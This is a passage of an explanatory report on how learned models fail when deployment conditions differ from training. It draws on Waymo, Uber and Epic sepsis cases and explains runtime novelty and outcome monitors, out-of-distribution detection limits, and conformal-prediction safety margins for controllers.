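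The researchers worked for Waymo. The human rates are estimates too, since police reports miss many minor injuries, which the researchers had to correct for. Even so, the correction alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The cars still injure people. NHTSA (2026) describes a separate incident in January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries.

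This record is consistent with the recalls, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still behave badly in one rare situation. The comparison covers ordinary streets rather than freeways, and it ends before the release that caused the school bus problem. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car passes a school bus dangerously but hits nobody.

Rare failures in such a fleet also tend to come in groups. The cars all run much the same software, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead others. Five cars entered closed zones in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on Highway 101 on a third day. When failures are grouped like this, a long record without a serious crash gives less assurance than it would if each driver erred independently.

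### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outside researchers published a thorough test of it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 with whether the patients developed sepsis. Patients did so in 2,552 of the stays. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic reported figures of 76% to 83% in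 its own documentation.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. It also did little to help doctors find cases they had overlooked, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

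Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model for the hospital, as customers should do before using it. This addresses only part of the criticism, because changing the alert threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms without changing the 63%, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Retraining the model on the hospital's own records might change that figure.

The test showed that the model did poorly at this hospital, but not why. Some of its inputs, such as orders for antibiotics, probably reflected what doctors already suspected, so the model would have learned partly from their decisions, as in the pneumonia records. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on about 77,000 hospital stays at the same university in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted scores from the entire stay, the model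 ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it was close to chance, so the model was least accurate before doctors suspected an infection, when a warning would have been most useful.

A model that predicts poorly can still be useful if its alerts prompt staff to act. In a randomised trial in an emergency department, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) showed the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients but not others. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The trial measured the combined effect of the alerts and the pharmacists' response, so it does not contradict the poor accuracy found in Michigan.

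Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. According to the medical news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. These changes address the likely causes of the model's errors. But with local training, hospitals may be using different versions, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

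### Where the mismatch came from and what the repairs achieved

| Case | Likely source of the mismatch | Basis for the explanation | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Representation: no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and lost tracking history | NTSB investigation of the car's data | Worked in a simulation of the same crash |
| Waymo, school buses | A software change that upset an existing feature | Waymo's own analysis | Incidents continued, at an unknown rate |
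| Waymo, freeway closures | Failure to recognise the zone, wrong priorities, or both | Waymo's own analysis, which leaves this open | Cars entered a closure again within five months |
| Epic sepsis model | Data: inputs and definitions that reflected doctors' decisions | Inference from outside tests | Depends on each hospital's version |

In these four cases, companies could make more precise repairs when investigators better understood the cause. Uber could fix a specific design choice because the log showed its effect at each step. Waymo's freeway notice gives two possible causes, and the behaviour came back. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Uber's repair was tested far less severely than Waymo's because Waymo's cars returned to freeways across several cities.

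The cases also differ in what warning the system gave. The Uber car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to do anything useful. The Waymo car in Austin stopped in time and requested help, but the help it received was wrong. The sepsis model raised thousands of alerts, most of which were false.

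## Can a system detect that its model no longer applies?

The Uber car sounded its alert too late, and most of the sepsis model's alerts were false. A useful monitor has to avoid both problems. An *input monitor* checks whether current inputs differ from the training data. It can raise an alarm before the model makes an error, but an unfamiliar input is only indirect evidence that the model is wrong. An *outcome monitor* compares the model's predictions with what then happens. It measures error directly, but only after the error has occurred.

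### How an input monitor works

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple input monitor for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. During development, the monitor computes four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It fits a distribution to each property and sets cut-offs at the extremes, for example at the most unusual 1%. In flight, it computes the same properties for each new image and raises an alarm if any falls outside its range. If the properties vary independently and each range leaves out 1% of ordinary images, about 4% of ordinary images will trigger an alarm.

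Four such numbers may reveal fog or a faulty camera, but they say little about what is in the picture. Other monitors therefore use the features that a neural network computes just before its final answer. A common distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, is

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where z is the list of features for the new input, μ_c is the average for class c in the training data, and Σ describes how widely the features normally spread around these averages. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the features rarely vary.

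A density score estimates how probable the input is under the training distribution, and a confidence score uses the probability the model assigns to its most probable answer. Pessimistic planners penalise *ensemble disagreement*, the difference between several models' predictions, and this disagreement can also trigger an alarm. A *two-sample drift test* compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch of training inputs. It can detect a slow change that no single input would reveal, but the system has to collect a batch first.

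Dario and colleagues also discuss monitors for the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions a system is designed for. Their runway detector is meant only for clear daylight without fog or rain. But the data contain no weather records, so their monitor can check only the aircraft's position and angle.

### How an outcome monitor works

A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will go and soon finds out where they went. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, use these errors to detect a change in conditions:

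1. After each prediction, the monitor waits for the true path and computes the error.
2. It pairs each error with the one before it and collects the pairs in blocks of 50 time steps.
3. It computes a distance D between the distribution of pairs in the block and the distribution in normal driving.
4. It updates a running total, W ← max(0, W + D − ζ), where the offset ζ is about the distance that normal blocks produce by chance.
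5. It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

In normal driving, D − ζ averages about zero or less, so the total stays low. After a change, the total keeps rising, even if no single block is alarming. Guo and Su's bound on the detection delay grows in proportion to b, while the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with b, so a modest increase in delay can prevent many false alarms. The guarantee holds only if the change shifts the errors by more than the offset.

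On three sets of real driving data, the monitor ranked shifted driving above normal driving 84% to 93% of the time. The better of two methods that evaluated each error separately did so 62% to 74% of the time. The shifts were artificial, made by moving recorded paths by about half a metre on average. This more than doubled the prediction errors, but real snow may change traffic in other ways.

Robots can use the same principle with a world model, by comparing the next state it predicts with the one observed. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys several monitors that do this. One, Check-VLA, uses a world model that developers train separately from the robot's policy and then leave unchanged. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor whose developers can set its alarm threshold from successful runs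 alone, without recording failures.

### Why an input monitor misses ice

Suppose a car with the dry-road braking model drives onto the slippery surface at 20 m/s. Speed is the model's only input, and 20 m/s is an ordinary speed, so distance scores, density scores and drift tests flag nothing unusual. Ensemble disagreement does not help either, because every model that fits the dry-road data predicts the same braking distance, 25.5 m.

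An outcome monitor does detect the problem. The car begins to brake 30 m from an obstacle. After half a second it should have slowed to 16.1 m/s, but it is still moving at 18.5 m/s, and an ordinary speed sensor can easily measure the difference. By then the obstacle is about 20 m away and the car needs another 58 m to stop.

The driver could test the brakes earlier, on an empty stretch of road, but would have to brake fairly hard. The car can still decelerate at up to 2.9 m/s² on the slippery surface, so gentler braking works equally well on both surfaces and produces no error to detect. An outcome monitor can only detect errors that the system's own actions reveal. To get a warning before braking, the car needs another input related to friction, such as road temperature.

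Input monitors can also miss a planner's bad plans. Novelty scores largely failed to distinguish good plans from bad ones that a planner had optimised against its model.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 frames from a car's camera is novel, and an input monitor flags 95% of novel frames and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million frames, 100 are novel and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary frames, so 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct. At 10 frames a second, the car gets about six false alarms a minute, while a novel frame appears on average once every 17 minutes. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about one ordinary frame in 10,500.

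Combining evidence from several frames helps because new conditions usually last longer than one frame. If the monitor's errors on different frames are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of novelty by 95 (the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% false alarm rate). The probability that conditions are novel is 0.9% after one flag, 47% after two in a row and 99% after three. A car that waits for three flags in a row would get a false alarm about once in 28 hours of driving instead of six times a minute. It would still detect 86% of lasting changes within the first three frames, and most of the others soon afterwards.

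Real frames are not independent. If a low sun causes one false flag, it will probably cause the next fifty too, so waiting for three flags achieves very little. Guo and Su found a similar pattern in ordinary prediction errors, which stay low in routine traffic but stay high for several steps in dense traffic or after an abrupt manoeuvre. Their monitor uses pairs of consecutive errors to learn how often errors normally switch between low and high.

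A second type of evidence can also reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts a failure only when the robot's observations are unusual and its policy is uncertain which action to take. This rule gave far fewer false alarms than one triggered by either signal alone, and it still predicted 91% of failures. The either-signal rule is faster, which may justify its extra false alarms where a failure could injure someone.

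### When novelty detection is learnable

The developer of an input monitor usually has only familiar data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is enough. It considers a set of possible situations, each with a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of novel inputs, and an unknown share α of inputs that are novel during use. Detection is *learnable* if a single algorithm, trained on a growing amount of familiar data, approaches the lowest error that any available rule can achieve in each situation.

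A necessary condition is

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where R_in is a rule's error on familiar inputs, R_out is its error on novel ones, R_α is its error on the mixture, and each minimum is over all available rules. In effect, a single rule has to be best for both kinds of input.

This condition fails if a monitor receives only a car's speed, icy roads count as novel, and cars drive at the same speeds on icy and dry roads. Accepting every input gives no errors on dry roads, and rejecting every input gives none on icy roads, so the right side is zero. But on the mixture, every rule has an error of at least the smaller of α and 1 − α. The best rule depends on how common ice is, which can't be learned from dry-road data. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if every situation is possible, because in some situations familiar and novel inputs overlap in this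 way.

Detection can be impossible even without overlap. A finite dataset has gaps, and the data can't show whether a gap belongs to familiar conditions that have not come up yet or to novel ones. Fang and colleagues proved this under some assumptions about the available rules. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed may differ from one situation to another, and so disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

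Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions that make detection possible. The simplest is that familiar and novel inputs are at least a known distance τ apart. The monitor can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. But the developer has to get τ from somewhere other than the familiar data.

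Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, and in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) they prove similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs by novelty. These theorems apply to detectors that must succeed in every situation in the set, including the worst. A detector may still work well in the situations it encounters, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this is one reason practical methods do better than the theory implies.

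### Whether common detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors measure something other than novelty. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two were almost the same. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance ranked dogs as more unusual than familiar images only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

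Confidence scores do not distinguish doubt about which class is right from doubt about whether any class is right. A photograph of two familiar objects gets a low score, while a new object that strongly resembles one class gets a high score. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the confidence-based methods also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel images.

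Ensembles have a related problem. Their models agree more as the training data grows, but novel inputs do not become rarer. In an experiment with another method that measures uncertainty about a model's parameters, detection got worse with more training data.

Density scores do not account for what novel inputs are like. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and novel ones follow an equally wide curve centered on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density score, although 2 is far more likely to be novel.

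Detection improves only slowly with scale. Even with features from the largest model tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, a simple classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and novel images misranked more than 5% of familiar-novel pairs. Other detectors that use those features linearly are unlikely to do much better, and the practical methods did worse. Choosing the most useful features for one set of novel images improved the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average, but made it worse at detecting other sets.

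The evidence is convincing for detectors built on classifiers. It does not cover outcome monitors, which do not depend on how novel an input looks. For safety, whether the model handles an input correctly matters more than whether the input comes from a new distribution. As Dario and colleagues point out, a model can handle some novel inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. For example, the braking model works on a dry road in a new city.

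*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that some apparent detection failures are caused by flawed tests. One detector scored 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, where 0.5 is chance. The "novel" documents were memos, but the model's training data also contained memos, so the detector correctly classed them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the score rose to 0.911. He calls his findings complementary to those of Li and colleagues, and his corrected tests support theirs. In 19 settings, a classifier given labelled examples of novel inputs recognised such inputs well from the model's responses to small disturbances, but detectors without those examples performed worse.

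### Recent results on realistic shifts

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from ImageNet's test data that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. The original labellers had assigned them to classes by mistake, such as labelling a small striped fish as an electric ray. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of model and detector also accepted at least 51% of these novel ones. For models trained to classify ImageNet, the lowest rate was 64%.

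These images are unusually hard because they had already misled people, so a detector would miss fewer novel objects in ordinary use. But on equally hard images, the base-rate problem becomes much worse. If a monitor catches 49% of novel frames and flags 5% of ordinary ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is novel, only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. A good result with one model also may not carry over to another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors on 56 models and found that a detector's performance depends strongly on the model it is paired with, and that a more accurate model can make detection worse.

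Novelty is also a weak sign that a robot will fail. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five novelty scores on a robot policy that succeeded in 40% of its attempts. The scores had balanced accuracies between 0.54 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged.

Higher scores need checking because a monitor may earn them mainly by detecting that the robot is taking too long, which gives little early warning. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a test in which a simple counter of the robot's steps separated failures from successes perfectly, presumably because failed attempts last longer. In the same work, a more sophisticated monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the evaluation controlled for how early its evidence came.

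### Learning when to stop

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train a policy together with a rule for when it should stop. The learner receives recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only of the same expert's states in the new environment. For example, a developer might have full control data from cars in one city and only dashcam videos from another. The two environments may differ arbitrarily in how actions change the state.

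The basic version of the SeqRejectron algorithm finds all the candidate policies that match every action recorded in training. It chooses one to act and a few others as validators. The system stops at the first step where any validator would take a different action from the chosen policy. The algorithm uses the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that rarely disagree too late there.

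The guarantee has two parts. The policy rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert up to the moment it stops. With n recordings of each kind, both the stopping rate and the loss relative to the expert, as a share of the highest possible cost, are with probability 1 − δ at most

6√(6k log|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and k is log₂(5/δ), rounded up. The number of steps in an episode does not appear in the formula. The bound is demanding, however. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, getting both quantities below 10% takes about a million recordings of each kind.

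The practical version approximated the algorithm and used only 30 labelled recordings. In these experiments, an expert took over whenever the policy stopped. The table shows the share of the performance gap between the unaided policy and the expert that these takeovers closed.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed (%) | Training episodes with a stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8 | 2.4 |
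| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98 | 6.2 |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89 | 2.4 |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61 | 3.5 |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51 | 1.6 |

On every task except Pendulum, a simple ensemble disagreement rule did about as well. The validators' training mattered more. In BipedalWalker, validators trained only on the original recordings closed 16% of the gap, while those also trained to disagree with the policy on states from the new environment closed 51%.

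Stopping helped little when the new environment led to familiar-looking states. With weaker changes in BipedalWalker it closed only 11% to 14% of the gap, and after a single shove at the start of the episode it closed none. The braking example has the same problem if the state contains only speed and distance, because the car approaches an icy stretch through familiar states and meets an unfamiliar one only after it starts to brake. The example also breaks an assumption of the basic theory, because a good driver brakes earlier on ice and so takes a different action in the same recorded state. Goel and colleagues extend the theory to such cases, but the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows.

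This method avoids the impossibility results for detectors that train only on familiar data because it uses recordings from the new environment, but those recordings may not exist before a system is deployed. The theory also sets no general limit on how often the policy stops in the new environment, and after a large change it may stop in nearly every episode. A policy that always stops would satisfy the second part of the guarantee but be useless. Goel and colleagues assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which understates the drawbacks of frequent stops on a road.

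### What a safe fallback requires

The fallback needs enough time to work. On the slippery surface, a car at 20 m/s needs 68 m to stop and travels another 20 m for every second of delay. With a one-second delay, the alarm has to come at least 88 m before the obstacle, long before a car relying on the dry-road model would start to brake. A late response can also be worse than none. In one version of Space Invaders, handing control to the expert late did worse than never stopping.

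The fallback should not depend on the model that has failed. An emergency system that uses the dry-road model to decide when to brake will brake too late on ice. A person can check the system independently, but needs time, attention and the right information. The Uber operator was looking at her phone, and the remote assistant in Austin gave the Waymo car a wrong answer.

How strongly a system should respond to an alarm depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a needless response. Dario and colleagues measure a monitor by the share of dangerous cases it stops, the share it misses, and the share of safe cases it rejects. Even an alarm with a 0.9% chance of being right is worth acting on if a missed danger is more than about 105 times as harmful as a needless response. Such an alarm may justify slowing down a little, but not handing control to a person six times a minute. A system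 can therefore take mild precautions on weak evidence and save drastic measures for strong evidence.

Stopping is not always safe, since a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard. A better fallback may be an action that works under many conditions, so that the system does not have to identify what has changed. If the car slows to 13 m/s whenever the monitor raises an alarm, it can stop within 30 m on both the dry and the slippery surface. This works only if the friction coefficient is never much below 0.3. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car would need almost 90 m to stop.

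## How can model error be bounded, and what do the bounds assume?

Slowing to 13 m/s after an alarm is safe only if the friction coefficient never falls much below 0.3. That condition bounds how wrong the dry-road model can be. A designer who has such a bound doesn't need to know what has changed on the road, but finding one that holds is hard.

### From an error bound to a safety margin

Suppose a model predicts that a car at 20 m/s will stop in 25.5 metres, and the true stopping distance never exceeds the prediction by more than r metres. The car is then safe if it starts braking at least 25.5 + r metres before an obstacle. More generally, a controller can surround each predicted state with a set that should contain the true state, and choose only actions that are safe for every state in the set.

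A *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in at a given time if the error bound holds. Because errors compound, these sets usually grow with each step, but they stay smaller if the controller corrects deviations along the way. *Robust predictive control* is a form of model-predictive control in which the planner looks for the best sequence of actions that keeps every reachable set, not just the predicted path, clear of obstacles.

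A *barrier function* provides a margin without a long prediction. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Let f̂(x,u) be the rate of change of the state x that the model predicts under action u, and let the real rate differ from it by at most r. In the form given by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, the controller may choose only actions for which

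∇h(x)·f̂(x,u) + γh(x) ≥ r‖∇h(x)‖,

where γ is a positive constant. The first term is the predicted rate of change of h, and the model's error can lower the real rate by at most r‖∇h(x)‖. So h never falls faster than γh, which means that it can shrink towards zero but not cross it. For a robot that approaches a wall at speed v from a distance x, the condition becomes v ≤ γx − r. With γ = 1 per second and r = 0.2 m/s, the robot may approach at 1.8 m/s from two metres away and has to stop approaching at 20 cm.

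Like the small-gain condition, these methods turn an error bound into a guarantee but do not supply the bound. Engineers traditionally assumed a bound that holds for every state and action, which nobody can verify for a learned model. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the bound only has to hold along the trajectories the system follows, which a developer can record.

### How conformal prediction sets the bound

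*Conformal prediction* uses held-out errors to set a bound that new errors stay within at a chosen rate. For a controller, it works as follows:

1. After training the model, the developer runs the system n more times to collect *calibration trajectories*.
2. For each trajectory, the developer records the largest error the model makes at any moment.
3. The developer sorts these n numbers and uses the kth smallest as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the permitted failure rate.

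With 99 calibration trajectories and a 5% failure rate, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

This works because a new trajectory's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the other 99, provided nothing distinguishes the new trajectory from the old ones. The new error therefore has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95, in which case it cannot exceed the 95th smallest of the other 99.

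This argument doesn't depend on the model, so the guarantee holds for any model, however complicated, but a bad model gets a large bound. A finite bound at a 5% failure rate requires at least 19 trajectories, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

Because each number is the worst error on a whole trajectory, the bound covers all time steps together. The developer could instead calibrate each step separately and divide the permitted failure rate among the steps. With 50 steps, each would be allowed a 0.1% failure rate, and calibration would require at least 999 trajectories.

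The argument depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the trajectories does not affect their joint probability. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not for a set of summer trips followed by a winter trip.

### Safe on average, but not on ice

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across situations. The braking model is exact on dry roads and 42.5 m short on the 1% of trips where the road is slippery. Fewer than five of 99 calibration trips will almost always be slippery, so the 95th smallest error will almost always be zero. A margin of zero is enough on 99% of trips, more than guaranteed, but it is too small on every slippery trip.

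To get a guarantee for slippery roads, the developer would have to measure friction and calibrate on slippery trips alone. This would require at least 19 slippery trips, or about 1,900 trips in total. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Conformal Policy Control*. They consider an average guarantee natural for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about whether one action is safe in one context.

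The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a bound that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit this risk, but not the problem of the slippery roads, by replacing α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With both α and δ at 5%, this stricter version requires at least 600 trajectories instead of 19.

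### Checking a finished controller

Conformal prediction is easiest to apply to a controller that no longer changes. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a policy and a dynamics model together, calibrate the model's errors on 1,000 trajectories, and then compute reachable sets from 2,000 new starting states. A starting state passes if none of its reachable sets contains an unsafe state.

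On a version of CartPole with safety limits, their controller had a high certified probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps. None of the five existing safe-learning methods tested had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the drone tasks, two of those methods could be certified for about as long as the new one, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

The certified probability is only about 83% even if all 2,000 starting states pass. The formula takes the share of states that pass, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for the conformal bound and 0.95 for the confidence level. The theorem assumes that the conformal guarantee holds from every starting state, but it holds only on average over them. Correcting this lowers the certified probability by less than one percentage point if every state passes, but by about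 four points if only 60% do.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

*Coverage* is the share of new cases in which the error stays within the bound. If the total variation between the calibration and deployment distributions is ρ, no event's probability differs between them by more than ρ. So if the probability that the error exceeds the bound was at most α during calibration, it is at most α + ρ in deployment. When winter raises the share of slippery roads from 1% to 20%, ρ is 0.19, and a coverage guarantee of 95% can fall to 76%. In the braking example, the actual coverage of the zero margin falls from 99% to 80%.

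A developer who knows ρ can compensate by calibrating for a failure rate of α − ρ. With 99 trajectories, a permitted failure rate of 5% and a ρ of 2%, the bound is the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. If ρ is 4%, the bound is the largest error. Once ρ reaches 5%, this correction gives no finite bound, no matter how much calibration data there is, because one trajectory in 20 could be of a kind that never occurred during calibration, with an error of any size.

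Total variation measures how many trajectories change, but not by how much. A measure that accounts for the size of the changes can give a finite bound even if every trajectory changes. If no error grows by more than 2 m, for example, adding 2 m to the bound restores the guarantee. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use such a measure in *When Environments Shift*. They also reduce the shift that the added margin has to cover by training a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for the current conditions. The model receives these conditions as a measurable quantity, such as traffic density.

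Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where a car had to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. They created ten shifted environments, five of which also supplied training data for the generative model, and aimed for 90% coverage. In the first set of tests, the car planned once at the start and then followed its plan:

- With errors recorded in a single environment, collisions were frequent.
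- With synthetic errors but no extra margin, the car still had collisions.
- With synthetic errors and a margin for the remaining shift, the car was almost perfectly safe and met the coverage target in all ten environments.

When the car replanned at every step, the first two methods also had fewer collisions, even where their coverage was poor. New observations partly compensated for the failed bound, much as they did for controllers with inaccurate world models.

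The method needs an upper limit on the remaining shift, which Rahaman and colleagues state nobody can know without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made in the new conditions or, if there are none, from recordings made in the most similar conditions on record. A developer with only dry-road data has no recordings of frosty or similar conditions to use on the first night of frost.

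### Giving nearby data more weight

A model's error often depends on where the system is, so a single bound may be too large in familiar regions and too small elsewhere. *Weighted conformal prediction* gives each calibration point i a weight wᵢ, and the bound depends mostly on the points with the highest weights. In Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, the weight falls exponentially with the point's distance from the planned state and action. If the errors are independent, coverage is at least

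1 − α − 2Σwᵢtᵢ,

where tᵢ is the total variation between the error distributions at point i and at the planned state.

Concentrating the weight on the nearest calibration points reduces the loss of coverage but leaves less data to set the bound. The new case has a weight of 1 before normalisation, so at a 5% failure rate the weights of the calibration points must add up to at least 19. If the new case is far from all the calibration points, their weights total less than 19 and the bound becomes infinite.

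To calculate the lost coverage, the designer needs a smoothness constant that limits how fast the error distribution changes with distance. Srinivasan and colleagues call this a practical assumption, and it probably is for many systems, but it fails for the braking model. At 20 m/s, a dry road and an icy road are the same point in the recorded data, but the errors are 0 and 42.5 m. Because the distance between them is zero, no finite smoothness constant allows for this difference in error.

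Srinivasan and colleagues put the weighted bounds into a robust predictive controller and tested it in simulation. In one test, a car had to cross a region with no training data, where its steering and acceleration behaved differently. A planner with no safety margin failed in two of ten runs, a planner with a fixed-size margin failed once, and the new method never failed. With a simulated quadcopter, the new method succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four for the planner without a margin. One of the new method's two failures was a numerical problem rather than a collision.

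These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Even if the new method were no better than the planner without a margin, chance would produce a lead this large on the quadcopter about 8% of the time. Another of their tests is more worrying, because the bound failed when it was most needed. When a car first left the region covered by the training data, the model's errors fell outside the predicted sets, and they came back inside only as the controller collected new data.

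The guarantee also weakens with use. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a failure rate of 0.67% per step, and each new plan the controller makes lowers the guaranteed probability of safety by another 0.67 percentage points, so it reaches zero after 150 plans.

### Why using the bound can break it

Calibration data depends on the controller that was running when it was recorded. Suppose a developer records trajectories under one controller, computes an error bound from them, and builds the bound into a second controller. The second controller follows different trajectories, which the bound's guarantee does not cover. Recalibrating with the second controller gives a new bound, and building that in gives a third controller with the same problem.

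Other people's reactions can create the same circularity. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car do not show how they would behave if the car accelerated. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) suggests measuring such a shift in behavior after the fact, by comparing how often other agents leave their predicted sets with the rate fixed at calibration.

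Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that the circle can turn a safe system into an unsafe one. In their example, a number x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the control moves x in the opposite direction from the prediction. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which raises x in the real system, so every calibration trajectory is safe. With two-second trajectories and a 10% failure rate, the error bound is about 1.34.

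The developer builds a barrier-function controller with this margin and γ = 0.5. In the model, a positive u moves x away from the boundary, so the controller starts by applying a u of at least 0.84. In the real system, this pushes x down. The model's error is at least 2.5 from the start, far above the bound, and every trajectory becomes unsafe.

The conformal bound was calculated correctly, but it keeps only the size of each error, not its direction. It therefore doesn't show that a control works backwards, which the calibration data would have revealed and few engineers would overlook.

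### A shift budget for each update

The remedy proposed by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues is to change the controller gradually and to pay for each change with a larger margin. Suppose the current controller has the margin r₀, and calibration on its own trajectories gives the bound q. The next margin r has to satisfy

r ≥ q + κ|r − r₀|.

Here κ limits how much the model's error on a trajectory can grow per unit change in the margin. The *shift budget*, κ|r − r₀|, is an upper bound on the error that the update can add.

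For example, let r₀ be 2, q be 1 and κ be 0.3. Lowering the margin straight to 1 would be unsafe, because the new controller might cause errors of up to 1.3. The smallest margin that satisfies the condition is about 1.23. After the update, the developer collects new trajectories and repeats the process. Each update has a small chance of an unlucky calibration set, and these chances add up over many updates.

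One experiment compared three ways of setting the margin in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. Each update used 200 calibration trajectories and a coverage target of 90%.

| How the margin was set | Coverage (%) | Safe trajectories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8 | 100 |
| Recalibrated after each update, no budget | 87.2 | 100 |
| Recalibrated with a shift budget | 99.8 | 100 |

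The budget more than restored the coverage. But no trajectory became unsafe with any of the three methods. The inequality behind the barrier function assumes that the error points in the worst direction, so an error that exceeds the margin may do no harm if it points elsewhere. The maze therefore shows that a controller can invalidate its own bound in practice, but the evidence that this can make a system unsafe comes from the constructed example. In a second test, with an inverted pendulum, a single calibration worked well, and only the controller with no margin failed to stabilise the system.

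The main difficulty is finding κ. It depends on smoothness constants for the real system, the model and the controller, and the limit on κ derived from these constants grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. The simple update formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires it to be below one third. A designer can estimate part of κ from data, but this adds another possible source of error. For a system with an unknown patch of ice, the data would have to include the ice.

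### Limiting a policy by what it knows about itself

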